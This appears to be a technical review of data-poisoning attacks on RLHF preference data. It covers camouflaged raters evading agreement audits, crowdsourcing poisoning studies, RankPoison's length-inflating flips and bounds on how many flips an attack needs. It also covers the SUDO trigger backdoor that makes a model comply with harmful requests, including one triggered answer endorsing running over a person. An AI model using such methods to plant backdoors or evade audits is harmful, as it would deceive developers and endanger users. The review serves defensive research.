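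Flips on near-ties can still influence a reward model if they all favour the same kind of answer. If honest raters split evenly on 100 similar comparisons, the best-fitting gap is zero. Reversing 10 of the labels on one side makes the split 60 to 40 and the gap 0.41. In the earlier group of 100 comparisons that split 88 to 12, reversing 10 labels changed the gap by 0.73. The near-tie flips moved the gap a little over half as far but reduced agreement by only a small fraction as much. By themselves they only decide close calls, but if they consistently favour longer answers, for example, that preference could spread to clearer cases.

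Under the formula, the raters a developer has most reason to value can also flip the most labels. Without falling below the threshold, a rater with an honest agreement rate of 0.90 could flip 25% of their labels, while a rater with an honest rate of 0.70 could flip none. A stricter threshold lowers everyone's allowance, but a cut-off of 75% would probably have removed more than half of the screened InstructGPT raters, whose average agreement with each other was 72.6%.

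### Sampling error

A developer can only estimate a rater's true agreement rate from the overlap set. For an honest rater with a true rate of 0.80, the standard error over 100 audited comparisons is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100), or 0.04, and the rater would score below the 70% threshold about 0.6% of the time. A camouflaged rater who uses the whole allowance has a true rate of 0.70 and would pass about 55% of the time. One who uses half the allowance, flipping 6.25% of labels at t = 0.90, has a true rate of 0.75 and would pass about 90% of the time (own calculations from the binomial distribution).

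Auditing more comparisons makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the allowance. With 1,000 audited comparisons, the standard error falls to about 0.013. An audit of that size would usually expose a rater who went well beyond the allowance, but the rater whose true rate is 0.75 would now pass almost every time.

Audited comparisons also accumulate slowly. If the overlap set contains 5% of a rater's work, the developer has 100 audited comparisons only after the rater has labelled 2,000. A rater who flips 12.5% of labels would have put 250 flips into the data by then.

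### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the developer picks the audited comparisons at random from everything the rater labels. Many ordinary decisions can break this assumption, such as building the overlap set mostly from short, easy prompts. Suppose the rater flips 12.5% of labels at t = 0.90, but the targeted comparisons are only half as likely as others to be audited. The rater would then score 74% instead of 70%. If the targeted comparisons were never audited, the flips would not affect the score. Sampling them more heavily makes the flips more visible.

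The formula also assumes that the rater can't tell which comparisons are audited. Some developers test raters with gold questions, which are comparisons whose labels the developers already trust. If developers reuse the same questions, raters may learn to recognize them or tell each other about them. A rater who recognized half of the audited comparisons and labelled those honestly would double their allowance, from 12.5% to 25% in the main example (own calculation). Sending ordinary comparisons to a second rater avoids this problem, as long as nothing on the screen marks them as checks.

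A third assumption is that the threshold and the rater's behaviour stay the same over time. If a developer drops the lowest-scoring tenth of raters every month, the threshold moves with the rest of the pool. A running average over a rater's career can also hide a change in behaviour. Someone who labels 1,000 comparisons honestly and then flips a quarter of the next 500, again at t = 0.90, would have an average agreement of 73% over their career but 60% over those last 500 (own calculation). Tahmasebian and colleagues left such changes for future work because their experiments used a fixed set of workers and tasks.

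Graded labels need a different formula. On HelpSteer2-Preference's scale from −3 to 3, reversing a slight preference moves a label from 1 to −1, while reversing a strong one moves it from 3 to −3. Under quadratic weighting, the strong reversal adds nine times as much disagreement as the slight one (own arithmetic). An auditor who relies on a weighted kappa would therefore be less likely to notice slight reversals.

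A more basic problem is that developers rarely know t for a particular group of comparisons, because measuring it requires several honest labels on each comparison. Raters also have to guess t, so a real rater would target near-ties less precisely than the table assumes.

### Disguised attacks in crowdsourcing

Researchers have tested related attacks in crowdsourcing, where online workers label the same items and an algorithm combines their labels to infer the correct answers. In *Attack under Disguise*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) attacked one such algorithm, Dawid-Skene, by adding simulated malicious workers to three datasets of real labels. The real workers had judged whether 2,134 photographs showed a genuine smile, whether 8,315 pairs of descriptions referred to the same product, and whether 1,000 tweets were positive about a company. Each photograph had about 8 labels, each product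 pair 3 and each tweet 20 (calculated here from the totals).

The simulated attacker knew the aggregation method and all the honest workers' labels. An optimization program chose the malicious labels to maximize the number of items whose inferred answer changed plus the malicious workers' estimated reliability. It alternated between running Dawid-Skene and adjusting the malicious labels to increase this total. The malicious workers agreed with honest ones on items whose answers they had little chance of changing, which gave them more influence over the rest.

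When 27% of the workers were malicious, they changed the inferred answer for nearly half of the photographs. Two malicious workers, 3% of the total, changed over 10% of the answers by giving 250 labels each. Their 500 labels changed more than 213 answers, and the average honest worker had given 277 labels (own arithmetic). Workers who labelled at random or always contradicted the expected answer had comparatively little effect.

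When 5% of workers were malicious, Dawid-Skene estimated very low reliability for those who always contradicted the others and about 0.5 for those who guessed. Its estimates for the disguised workers were high compared with those for honest workers. In this experiment, discounting unreliable workers therefore stopped the crude attacks but gave the disguised workers extra weight.

The tweets were much harder to attack. About 2% of their answers or fewer changed, even when 27% of workers were malicious. Having 20 labels per tweet probably helped, but the number of labels can't fully explain the differences between datasets, because the product pairs had fewer labels than the photographs and changed less. Honest workers may have disagreed more about smiles in the photographs, which would have made those answers easier to overturn.

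Tahmasebian and colleagues object to counting every changed answer as a success for the attacker, since some changes may turn a wrong answer into a right one, so they measured accuracy against the true answers instead. The figure of nearly half counts changed answers, and doesn't mean that accuracy fell by nearly half.

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) extended the attack to numerical scores, which some preference datasets also collect, in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*. They tested two methods that estimate each item's value and give more influence to workers whose scores are usually close to the estimates. In their Emotion dataset, 38 workers scored 700 texts between −100 and 100 for emotions such as surprise, with 10 scores per text. The attacker targeted 60 texts and, to avoid standing out, kept each false score within the range of that text's honest scores.

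With 10% malicious workers, the average estimation error on the targeted texts rose to 93.69 under one of the methods. The error is a squared distance, so this corresponds to a typical shift of about 9.7 points on a 200-point scale (own arithmetic). Under the study's sampling rule, that attack used four malicious workers and only one false score per targeted text. The malicious workers also gave up on some targets they had little chance of moving, which made them look more like the majority. When they made up 20% of the workforce, both methods rated them as more reliable than honest workers.

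Fang and colleagues also tested two defences. One sorts the scores for each item into groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages. The other removes the workers whose absence would change the estimates most, but it requires the developer to know that an attack is happening and how many workers are malicious. Both reduced the damage, but neither was fully effective when a large share of workers were malicious.

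#### Attacks on chosen items

The closest match to a camouflaged rater is one of the attacks tested by Tahmasebian and colleagues, in which malicious workers answered a targeted subset of tasks incorrectly and the rest correctly. The workers didn't need to know the aggregation method or other workers' answers. The researchers compared eight aggregation methods on product pairs and tweets, targeting 20% of the product tasks and 10% of the tweets.

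Adding more attackers generally raised overall accuracy, because most of their labels were correct, but lowered accuracy on the targeted tasks. Dawid-Skene, which was among the most resistant methods when workers gave wrong answers everywhere, was among the most vulnerable to this targeted attack. The researchers say this is because it doesn't distinguish targeted from untargeted tasks when it estimates reliability. A neural network that didn't explicitly estimate each worker's reliability was more resistant. The attackers lost some of their advantage as they targeted more tasks, because each attacker then had a less accurate record.

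This simple rule even did more damage than an optimized attack with full knowledge when there were few malicious workers. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the optimized attack targeted 1% or less of the tasks. But it suggests that an attacker could benefit from selective honesty without seeing other people's labels.

Choosing which items to label can help an attacker too. Chen, Yang and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* that malicious workers can pick items on which honest workers already disagree, where a wrong label looks less suspicious and can more easily change the result. They report that this selection made attacks more successful on four real datasets. Flipping near-ties is the equivalent strategy for comparisons. A rater whose employer assigns the comparisons can't choose them as freely, but can still decide which ones to label honestly.

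#### What does not carry over to preference data

Most of these crowdsourcing tasks have a correct answer. Two descriptions either refer to the same product or they don't, so researchers can measure the damage against the truth. In preference data, many comparisons between two answers have no correct choice, so the developer has less to check the labels against. Tahmasebian and colleagues make a similar distinction between crowdsourced facts and recommender systems, where ratings express personal opinions.

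The number of labels per item also matters. The attackers in these experiments had to outweigh honest labels on the same item, and high estimated reliability helped them by giving their votes more weight. Comparisons usually get only one label, so no honest label counters a flip, and a good agreement score helps the rater mainly by keeping them employed.

In another respect, crowdsourcing is easier to attack, because the attacker succeeds by changing the inferred answer to a single item. In reward modelling, honest labels on similar comparisons can counteract a flip. Finding out how much a 10% change in inferred answers would change reward scores therefore requires training a reward model on the corrupted data.

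## How many flipped labels bias a reward model

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on deliberately flipped labels and then used those models to train chatbots. Their method, RankPoison, is meant to make a chatbot write longer answers while keeping it about as safe as before. Companies often charge for language models by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word, so longer answers cost users more. The developer would be more likely to notice the attack if it also made the chatbot much less safe.

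The researchers used PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of 330,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained only on the harmlessness labels. They taught the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-7B to follow instructions, trained a reward model from it, and then trained the policy with PPO. They did this once with the original labels and again with 5% of them flipped, or about 16,500 (own arithmetic).

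### How RankPoison chooses its flips

RankPoison first finds the comparisons in which the rejected answer is longer, so that every flip rewards length.

Some of these flips would also teach the reward model to favour harmful answers. If a short refusal beat a long set of instructions for a crime, flipping the label would reward the instructions. RankPoison therefore scores the candidates with a clean reward model, trained on the original labels, and keeps those with the smallest reward gaps, enough to make up a quarter of the dataset. This filter is fairly loose. If the shorter answer wins in half of all comparisons, the filter keeps half of the candidates (own example).

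RankPoison then flips the remaining candidates with the greatest differences in length until the poison share reaches 5%.

For comparison, the researchers also flipped 5% of the labels, picking them at random from the candidates found in the first step, so each flip still favoured a longer answer. A rater could do the same without software by sometimes choosing the longer answer when the shorter one was better.

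### Results at a 5% poison share

The table includes a version of RankPoison without the quality filter, which flips the comparisons with the largest length differences regardless of their reward gaps.

| Measure | Original labels | Random flips | RankPoison | RankPoison without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test comparisons where the reward model scores the longer answer higher | 41.52% | 46.06% | 50.17% | 51.67% |
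| Test comparisons where it scores the safer answer higher | 69.92% | 69.86% | 68.95% | 65.76% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63.10 | 73.51 | 85.63 | 116.12 |
| Prompts with a longer answer than the clean chatbot's | – | 57.09% | 73.10% | 82.41% |
| Harmful answers | 7.41% | 13.65% | 9.90% | 16.67% |

RankPoison made the chatbot's answers 36% longer on average, and random flips made them 17% longer (own arithmetic). RankPoison's reward model still scored the longer of two answers higher only about half the time, so it had no general preference for long answers. The flips had mostly cancelled out the original data's bias toward short answers. PPO then turned this moderate change in scores into a large change in the length of the chatbot's answers.

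Safety tests of the reward model alone would have given a developer little warning. Its accuracy on them fell by about one percentage point under RankPoison and hardly at all under random flips, although random flips nearly doubled the share of the chatbot's answers that were harmful. Wang and colleagues list this as an unresolved problem, because a reward model that ranks test answers more accurately doesn't necessarily produce a safer chatbot. The amount of training also had an unpredictable effect. Training the reward model for one pass over the data instead of two gave it the strongest preference for longer answers, but the chatbot trained from it wrote the shortest answers in that test.

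General quality tests would not have exposed the attack either. GPT-4 rated the RankPoison chatbot more helpful on 17.78% of questions, the clean one more helpful on 11.61%, and the two equal on the rest.

The attack also worked on a larger model, LLaMA-13B, where RankPoison produced longer answers on 73.69% of prompts and raised harmful answers only from 4.71% to 5.37%. *PoisonBench*, which tested 22 language models on poisoned preference data, likewise found that larger models are not always more resistant.

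On the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public dataset, RankPoison produced longer answers on 69.11% of prompts, but flipping 5% of the labels at random had almost no effect. Random flipping raised the average length from 42.34 to 42.49 tokens and produced longer answers on only 42.74% of prompts. This suggests that an ineffective attack can score well below 50% on this measure, probably because answers of equal length don't count as longer.

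### Smaller and larger shares

Wang and colleagues also tried poisoning 1%, 3%, 10% and 20% of the data. At 1%, neither method made answers longer on more than half of the prompts. RankPoison needed at least 3% to do so, or about 9,900 flips in a dataset of this size (own arithmetic).

When more than 5% of the labels were flipped, RankPoison became noticeably less effective. The quality filter always left the same 25% of the data to choose from, so flipping more labels meant including comparisons with smaller differences in length. The decline therefore comes from running out of good candidates, and doesn't mean reward models become more resistant when more labels are corrupt.

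The 3% minimum applies to one goal on one dataset, and other goals may need fewer flips. In another experiment, the researchers flipped 5% of labels in favour of answers with more exclamation marks. The frequency of exclamation marks in the chatbot's answers rose from 1.70% to 76.31%, a much larger change than in length. One possible reason is that the original labels favoured short answers, so the length flips had to overcome an existing preference. Honest raters judging harmlessness probably paid little attention to exclamation marks, in which case few of their labels would have opposed those flips.

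### Longer answers to "How" questions

One variant of the attack aimed to make the chatbot write longer answers only when a question began with "How". This trigger occurs naturally in the data, unlike the secret words in other trigger attacks, so a rater could use it without writing any prompts. The researchers restricted the flips to "How" questions and tightened the quality filter from 25% of the dataset to 10%.

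The poisoned chatbot wrote longer answers than the clean one to 70.15% of "How" questions, which were the trigger, and 54.37% of other prompts. The reward model's preference for length was much more limited to the trigger. The share of comparisons in which it scored the longer answer higher rose from 32.89% to 64.82% on "How" questions, but only from 43.55% to 44.32% on other prompts. Some of this preference then spread to other prompts during PPO. Harmful answers increased mainly on prompts without the trigger, from 8.49% to 14.26%, compared with a rise from 1.87% to 2.61% on "How" questions.

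Fewer than 25% of the prompts contained the trigger, so a 5% poison share means the attacker flipped more than a fifth of the comparisons on "How" questions (own arithmetic). A developer could have found the problem by testing the reward model separately on these questions, where its safety accuracy fell from 70.97% to 60.15%. On all other prompts, its accuracy was slightly higher than the clean model's.

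### Small reward gaps and honest disagreement

The quality filter may also make RankPoison's flips harder to detect, since flipping close calls lowers a rater's agreement score only slightly. This assumes that honest raters disagree on comparisons with a small reward gap, which is an inference. Wang and colleagues designed the filter to preserve safety and did not measure agreement between raters.

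Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a small gap between two responses' reward scores implies a close call. Two honest raters would agree on 53% of comparisons at a gap of 0.5 and 79% at a gap of 2 (own calculation). Small gaps did indicate close calls for Anthropic's early helpfulness models, whose predictions closely matched raters' choices.

However, the link could be weaker for RankPoison. Its clean reward model identified the safer answer in only about 70% of test comparisons, and it presumably gave small gaps to some pairs that people would find easy to judge. A reward model trained on one label per comparison may also give a wide gap to a pair that people disagree about, because its training data doesn't record the disagreement. The filter is also loose, so many of the flipped pairs may have had moderate gaps. A developer could test the link by asking several raters to label the comparisons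 that RankPoison selects.

### Removing comparisons with high loss

As a simple defence, Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of training comparisons with the highest loss and retrained. The share of prompts with longer answers fell from 73.10% to 65.31%, but harmful answers rose from 9.90% to 11.96%. The reward model's safety accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level, so a developer could easily have concluded that the defence had worked.

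RankPoison's preference for small gaps probably explains part of this result. If the reward model scores the honest choice 0.5 points higher, a flipped label has a loss of 0.97. An honest label on a pair that the model ranks the wrong way round by 2 points has a loss of 2.13 (own calculation). The filter would remove the honest label first, even though that label would help correct the model. It would be better at catching flips on pairs that the model correctly scores far apart.

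*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that people often give preference data anonymously and that there is no gold standard to compare it with. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) concludes from that study and RankPoison that existing defences offer only limited protection against flipped labels.

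### Flips confined to one subject

A saboteur may target a subject rather than a style of writing. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) studied a dishonest software platform that flips labels only on comparisons involving hate speech. They took 6,192 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset, and their classifier found hate speech in 25% of them. The platform picked which of these hate speech comparisons to flip at random, without using a reward model.

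| Share of hate-speech comparisons flipped | Poison share of the whole dataset (own arithmetic) | Accuracy, DistilBERT reward model | Accuracy, GPT-2 reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 65.74% | 66.65% |
| 25% | 6.25% | 63.66% | 65.61% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 62.67% | 66.00% |
| 75% | 18.75% | 59.90% | 63.01% |
| 100% | 25% | 59.08% | 63.36% |

These accuracies come from a general test set and fell by only a few points even when every hate-speech label was flipped. Scores changed more clearly on texts related to the targeted subject, which the poisoned reward models generally rated higher than the clean ones did. Entezami and Naseh report that flipping a quarter of the hate-speech comparisons (about 390 labels, by my calculation) was enough to noticeably change the behaviour of the chatbots they trained.

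A rater could copy this attack more easily than RankPoison, because it only requires recognizing the subject. But the reward models had fewer than a billion parameters and were barely better than chance before any labels were flipped. GPT-2's accuracy also didn't fall steadily as the number of flips grew. The lowest share of flipped labels tested was above 6%, so the experiment doesn't show how few flips would be enough to bias a reward model.

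### Finding the cheapest set of flips

Experiments like these show that a particular set of flips works, but a smaller set might achieve the same result. Kusaka and colleagues asked how few flips would produce a given reward model. Their theory covers reward models that describe each answer by a fixed list of numbers, called features, and score it with a weighted sum of those features. Training adjusts only the weights.

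Let d be the difference between the features of the two answers in a comparison, r the weights, and θ the share of labels that favour the first answer. Training ends when

Σ θ d = Σ σ(r·d) d

where both sums run over all comparisons. The labels appear only on the left. Two sets of flips that change the left side by the same amount therefore lead to exactly the same reward model.

Suppose the answers in one comparison differ only in length, and those in a second differ only in flattery. In a third, the preferred answer is both shorter and less flattering, by the same amounts. Flipping the third label changes the left side exactly as much as flipping the first two together, so an attacker could replace two flips with one (own example).

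A large dataset offers many such substitutions because it has far more comparisons than the model has features. Anthropic's dataset has 160,800 comparisons, while the smallest model in the study uses 3,072 features, a ratio of about 52 to 1 (own arithmetic). Finding the substitution with the fewest flips is a convex optimization problem, so standard software can find the best solution rather than one that is only locally best. The solution can contain fractions of a flip, and rounding them to whole labels introduces some error. In tests on artificial data, the method reduced the number of flips once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

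Kusaka and colleagues then applied their method to RankPoison's flips at a 5% poison share. They trained language models directly with DPO and measured how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on the original labels.

| Dataset and model | Flips saved | Increase in length, RankPoison | Increase in length, cheaper flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
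| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| Anthropic's dataset, Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| Anthropic's dataset, Llama-2-7b | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| Anthropic's dataset, Llama-2-13b | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

The method saved more on Anthropic's dataset, which has more than twice as many comparisons as the version of PKU-SafeRLHF used in this study. It saved nothing on a third dataset, which had fewer training comparisons than features.

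The largest reductions in flips also came with a weaker attack. For Phi-3.5-mini on Anthropic's dataset, the increase in length was half as large with 30% fewer flips. The attack also lost some of its effect on the two Llama models, but results varied so much between runs that these losses are uncertain. The theory guarantees an identical result only when the features stay fixed, but DPO changed the whole model in these experiments. In any case, cutting flips by 8 to 30% would lower a 5% poison share only to between 4.6% and 3.5% (own arithmetic), so the amount of corruption needed wouldn't change much.

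### A minimum number of flips

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) derives a lower bound on the number of flipped labels an attack needs to succeed. It analyses DPO for a simplified language model that scores answers from fixed features, but the same reasoning applies to a reward model with fixed features.

The derivation starts from the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the training data's pull on the model's parameters. In the first section's example, where the reward gap was 2, an honest label pulled with a strength of 0.119 and a flipped label pulled the opposite way with a strength of 0.881. These strengths add up to 1 at any gap, because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. Replacing an honest label with a flipped one therefore always changes the gradient by the same vector, whatever the model has learned so far. In DPO, the size of this vector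 is β, the strength of the drift penalty, times the length of d.

Training ends where the gradient is zero. Suppose the attacker wants it to end at a particular set of parameters, and let g be the gradient of the original, uncorrupted loss at that point. The flips must then add up to −g to cancel it. The study assumes that every answer's feature vector has a length of at most 1, so d has a length of at most 2 and one flip can change the gradient by at most 2β. Together, k flips can change it by at most 2βk, which gives

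k ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. If β is 0.1 and ‖g‖ is 100, the attacker needs at least 500 flips (own example). An attacker who accepts a remaining gradient of length ε needs at least (‖g‖ − ε) / (2β).

The number of flips needed is usually higher than this minimum, because the minimum assumes that every flip pushes as hard as possible in exactly the right direction. The study also gives a stricter test that accounts for how similar the flips' directions are. A hundred flips with a strength of 1 each have a combined strength of 100 if they all push in the same direction, but only 10 if they push at right angles to each other (own calculation). Flips that all favour longer answers can therefore bias the model far more than the same number of careless mistakes.

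The study used Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, to test two algorithms that search for the best labels to flip. The simpler one repeatedly picks the comparison whose flip points most nearly towards the remaining target. The researchers chose 7 flips in a set of 50 comparisons and defined the target as the result of those flips. Both algorithms found exactly those 7, and the model trained on the corrupted labels ended up close to the target. The experiment shows that an attacker can find an efficient set of flips when one exists, but it doesn't estimate how many flips it takes to create a particular harmful behaviour.

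### Does a larger dataset need more flips?

The lower bound suggests that the number of flips needed grows with the dataset. The gradient g is a sum over all the comparisons, so doubling the dataset with similar comparisons roughly doubles both g and the minimum number of flips (own derivation). In the first section's group of 100 comparisons, honest raters split 88 to 12, and it took 38 flips to remove their preference. With 200 comparisons split 176 to 24, it would take 76 flips, the same share of the group.

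Two experiments offer weak evidence that the share of flipped labels matters more than the count. Wang and colleagues made LLaMA-7B's answers 36% longer with about 16,500 flips. Kusaka and colleagues used a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with 73,907 comparisons and made Llama-2-7b's answers 29% longer with about 3,700 flips (own arithmetic). Both teams flipped 5% of the labels, although Wang and colleagues flipped more than four times as many. The evidence is weak because the models and training methods also differed.

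Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied an attacker who adds invented comparisons to an existing dataset, knows everything about the training process, and can create a pair of answers with any desired difference in features. They proved upper bounds on how many comparisons the attacker needs to add, and these bounds grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset. No additions are needed if the original data already leads to the attacker's target.

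The Yang, Xu and Lai paper describes this as proof that an attacker must add a number of comparisons proportional to the dataset. The upper bounds don't show that, since a smaller number might also work. The lower bound that Nika and colleagues prove for DPO actually subtracts the size of the original dataset. It is roughly

(λ / 0.278) × (D − tolerance)² − n

where λ is the strength of a separate penalty on changes to the parameters, D is the distance between the starting parameters and the attacker's target, and n is the number of original comparisons. When n is large, the result can fall below zero, and the bound then says nothing. With λ = 1 and 100,000 comparisons, D would have to exceed about 167 plus the tolerance for the bound to be above zero (own calculation). Nika and colleagues argue that attackers' targets are usually far enough from the starting model, but this is a demanding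 condition for a large dataset.

They also use this bound to argue that DPO becomes harder to corrupt than RLHF with a reward model as the attacker's target moves further from the starting model. That conclusion depends on the same condition, so a developer with a large dataset shouldn't choose DPO for this reason alone.

A flip has more effect than a false label added to the same pair, because it also removes an honest label. In the group split 88 to 12, an attacker could force a tie with 38 flips but would need 76 added false labels. In a reward model with fixed features, if the attacker wants the worse answer to end up ahead by a gap of z, one flip does as much as 1 + e^z false labels added to the same pair. This is 2 for a tie and 3.7 for a gap of 1 (own derivation). An attacker who invents whole pairs can make up for this by designing more effective ones, so no fixed number of added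 comparisons equals one flip.

### What changes when the attacker is a rater

The main objection to applying these results to raters is that most of the attackers can search the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work limit the attacker to a small part of the data. Entezami and Naseh criticize earlier attacks for assuming such access, though the attacker in their own study, a dishonest platform, also receives the user's complete dataset. Kusaka and colleagues describe their attacker as an annotator but still assume access to the labelled dataset.

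The objection is strongest against the optimized attacks. To calculate the smallest set of flips, an attacker needs the features and labels of every comparison, and the right choice for one comparison depends on all the others. A rater who sees one comparison at a time can't do this, and so can't achieve most of the 8 to 30% reduction in flips.

It is weaker against RankPoison, because a rater can see which answer is longer and by how much. Even the quality filter doesn't require the developer's data. When the researchers replaced the clean reward model with BeaverDam-7B, a model that classifies harmful content, the chatbot wrote longer answers on 75.72% of prompts, slightly more than before. Harmful answers fell from 9.90% to 8.31%, though the reward model's safety accuracy dropped to 65.40%. A rater could also avoid flips that would obviously reward a harmful answer.

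A more serious obstacle is that raters can flip only the comparisons they are given. RankPoison flips the most useful 5% of a whole dataset. To corrupt the same share, a few raters must flip a much larger share of their own comparisons, including some that barely serve their goal. RankPoison becomes less effective above 5%, even with the entire dataset to choose from, which shows how quickly flipping less useful comparisons can weaken an attack.

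The random flips in *RLHFPoison* are therefore probably a better guide to what raters could achieve than the headline result. At a 5% poison share, they made answers 17% longer on one dataset and had almost no effect on another. A rater who chose which labels to flip by length would do better than random. The version of RankPoison without the quality filter suggests how much better, because it uses only information that a rater can see. It made answers 84% longer (own arithmetic), but it also more than doubled the share of harmful answers. A rater working by eye could change answer length a lot, but would find it harder to do so without other damage that the developer might notice.

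## How many corrupted comparisons plant a trigger

An attacker who wants longer answers has to outweigh honest raters who prefer shorter ones. If the attacker uses a secret word in the prompt as a trigger, no honest labels counteract it, because the word appears only in comparisons the attacker has corrupted. Honest labels could counteract the "How" trigger in *RLHFPoison*, because honest raters also labelled questions beginning with "How".

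Rando and Tramèr tested the attack closest to what a malicious rater could do, in which the same person writes the prompts and labels the replies. The attack is meant to make the model comply with harmful requests on any subject when the prompt contains a secret word, usually SUDO, and behave safely otherwise.

The researchers simulated this rater using the 42,537 harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's public dataset. They added the word to randomly chosen prompts and flipped the labels on those comparisons. They then trained reward models from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the language model Llama 2.

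### What 212 comparisons do to a reward model

Each reward model scored about 2,200 test comparisons, once unchanged and once with the trigger added to every prompt. The table shows how often each model gave the safer answer the higher score. I calculated the counts between 1% and 5%.

| Poison share | Corrupted comparisons | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
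| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 1,701 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

The clean 7B model ranks about 73% of triggered comparisons correctly, so a model that reversed all of its rankings would score about 27%. Corrupting 212 comparisons moved the reward model's accuracy two-thirds of the way from 73% to 27%, and corrupting 5% of comparisons moved it almost all the way (own arithmetic). The smallest share tested was 0.5%, so even fewer corrupted comparisons might do noticeable damage.

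Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed the same at every share of corrupted comparisons. A developer who tested the reward model only on ordinary prompts would therefore see nothing wrong.

The paper's text gives the smallest share as 0.05% in one place, but this is a misprint, since 212 is 0.5% of 42,537 and the results tables also give 0.5%. The introduction gives the drop as 75% to 44%, which matches the average across the two model sizes (own arithmetic).

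Choosing the comparisons carefully made no consistent difference. When Rando and Tramèr corrupted the comparisons whose two answers differed most in harmlessness, the attack was weaker than random selection at 0.5%, where triggered accuracy fell only to 49.1%, but stronger at 3%, where it fell to 29.0%. When they corrupted only comparisons with prompts about murder, accuracy was 54.4% at 0.5% and 36.3% at 1%. A rater would therefore not need a reward model or a view of the whole dataset to carry out this attack. Six other trigger strings also worked, including a single dollar sign.

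### Why a trigger needs so few comparisons

A word in the prompt accompanies both answers, so any points it adds to both scores cancel out in the reward gap. To learn the attack, the reward model has to judge harmfulness differently when the word is present. In a simplified model, let h be how much safer the first answer is than the second. The reward gap is then

w·h without the trigger, and (w + v)·h with it

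Honest comparisons make w positive, so the model scores safer answers higher. The attack succeeds when v falls below −w, because the model then scores the more harmful answer higher whenever the trigger word appears.

Honest comparisons don't contain the trigger word, so their loss doesn't depend on v and they can't push it back towards zero. In the earlier group of 100 similar comparisons, an attacker had to flip 39 labels to reverse the honest majority, but with a secret word, the attacker's labels are the only ones in the group. This is my own derivation for a model with a separate parameter for the trigger. Real reward models use the same parameters for every prompt, so honest comparisons may still interfere with the trigger.

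Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, used DPO to train language models directly on corrupted comparisons, pursuing the same harmful aim with and without a trigger. Without a trigger, they had to flip 25% of the labels to match the effect of flipping 50% at random, even when they picked the most influential comparisons. They considered such a large share impractical. With a trigger, flipping a random 4% to 5% of the labels was enough.

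### Why the policy held out until 5%

Corrupting the reward model took far fewer corrupt comparisons than corrupting the finished chatbot. Rando and Tramèr used the poisoned 7B reward models to train policies of both sizes with PPO. They then gave each policy 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and had a clean reward model score the harmfulness of the answers. The trigger had a clear effect only once 5% of the comparisons (about 2,100) were corrupt, ten times the number that had misled the reward model.

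One test prompt asks whether to run over a person who won't move out of the way of a car. With the trigger added, the 13B policy trained at 4% corruption asked the user to repeat the question, and the one trained at 5% answered yes.

The reward model's accuracy can't explain this jump, because it barely changed. The model ranked 30.4% of triggered comparisons correctly at 4% corruption and 28.2% at 5%. But accuracy only measures which answer scores higher, not by how much. The researchers found that more corruption also widened the score gap when the reward model preferred the wrong answer, which gives the policy a stronger incentive to produce harmful answers.

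More corruption also put more triggered prompts into the PPO stage, because the researchers reused the prompts from the comparisons there. This matters because the policy learns only from its own answers. If the starting model complied with 5% of triggered requests and wrote one answer to each prompt, one pass over the data would produce about 11 harmful answers for the reward model to reward with 212 triggered prompts, and about 106 with 2,127 (own example). With only 11 examples among more than 42,000 answers, the policy may never learn the pattern.

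Two changes lowered the required share to 3%. The first was to run PPO for two passes over the prompts instead of one, which gave the policy more chances to produce a harmful answer and be rewarded for it. The resulting trigger was weaker than with a single pass at 5%. The second was to corrupt only comparisons about murder, so the policy had to learn to comply with just one kind of request. That trigger worked well for murder but poorly for other subjects.

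Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF resists small attacks because it already copes with noisy labels from raters who often disagree. This doesn't fit their own results very well, because the reward model is the part that learns from those labels, and 212 corrupted comparisons were enough to mislead it. A better explanation seems to be that the policy has to discover the harmful behaviour by itself.

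#### What the experiment assumes

The result depends on several conditions, most of which favour the attacker:

- The developer reuses the prompts from the comparisons in PPO. If the PPO prompts came from elsewhere, the policy would never practise on the trigger.
- Nobody checks the labels for signs of an attack.
- One person both writes the prompt and labels it, and nobody else labels the same comparison.
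- The replies come from Anthropic's older models and not from the model under attack. A real attacker would see replies from the developer's own model and could adapt the prompts to it, which might make the attack stronger.

The researchers also left the corrupted data in the supervised stage, where the model learns to imitate preferred replies before RLHF. They state that the attack works without corrupted data in this stage.

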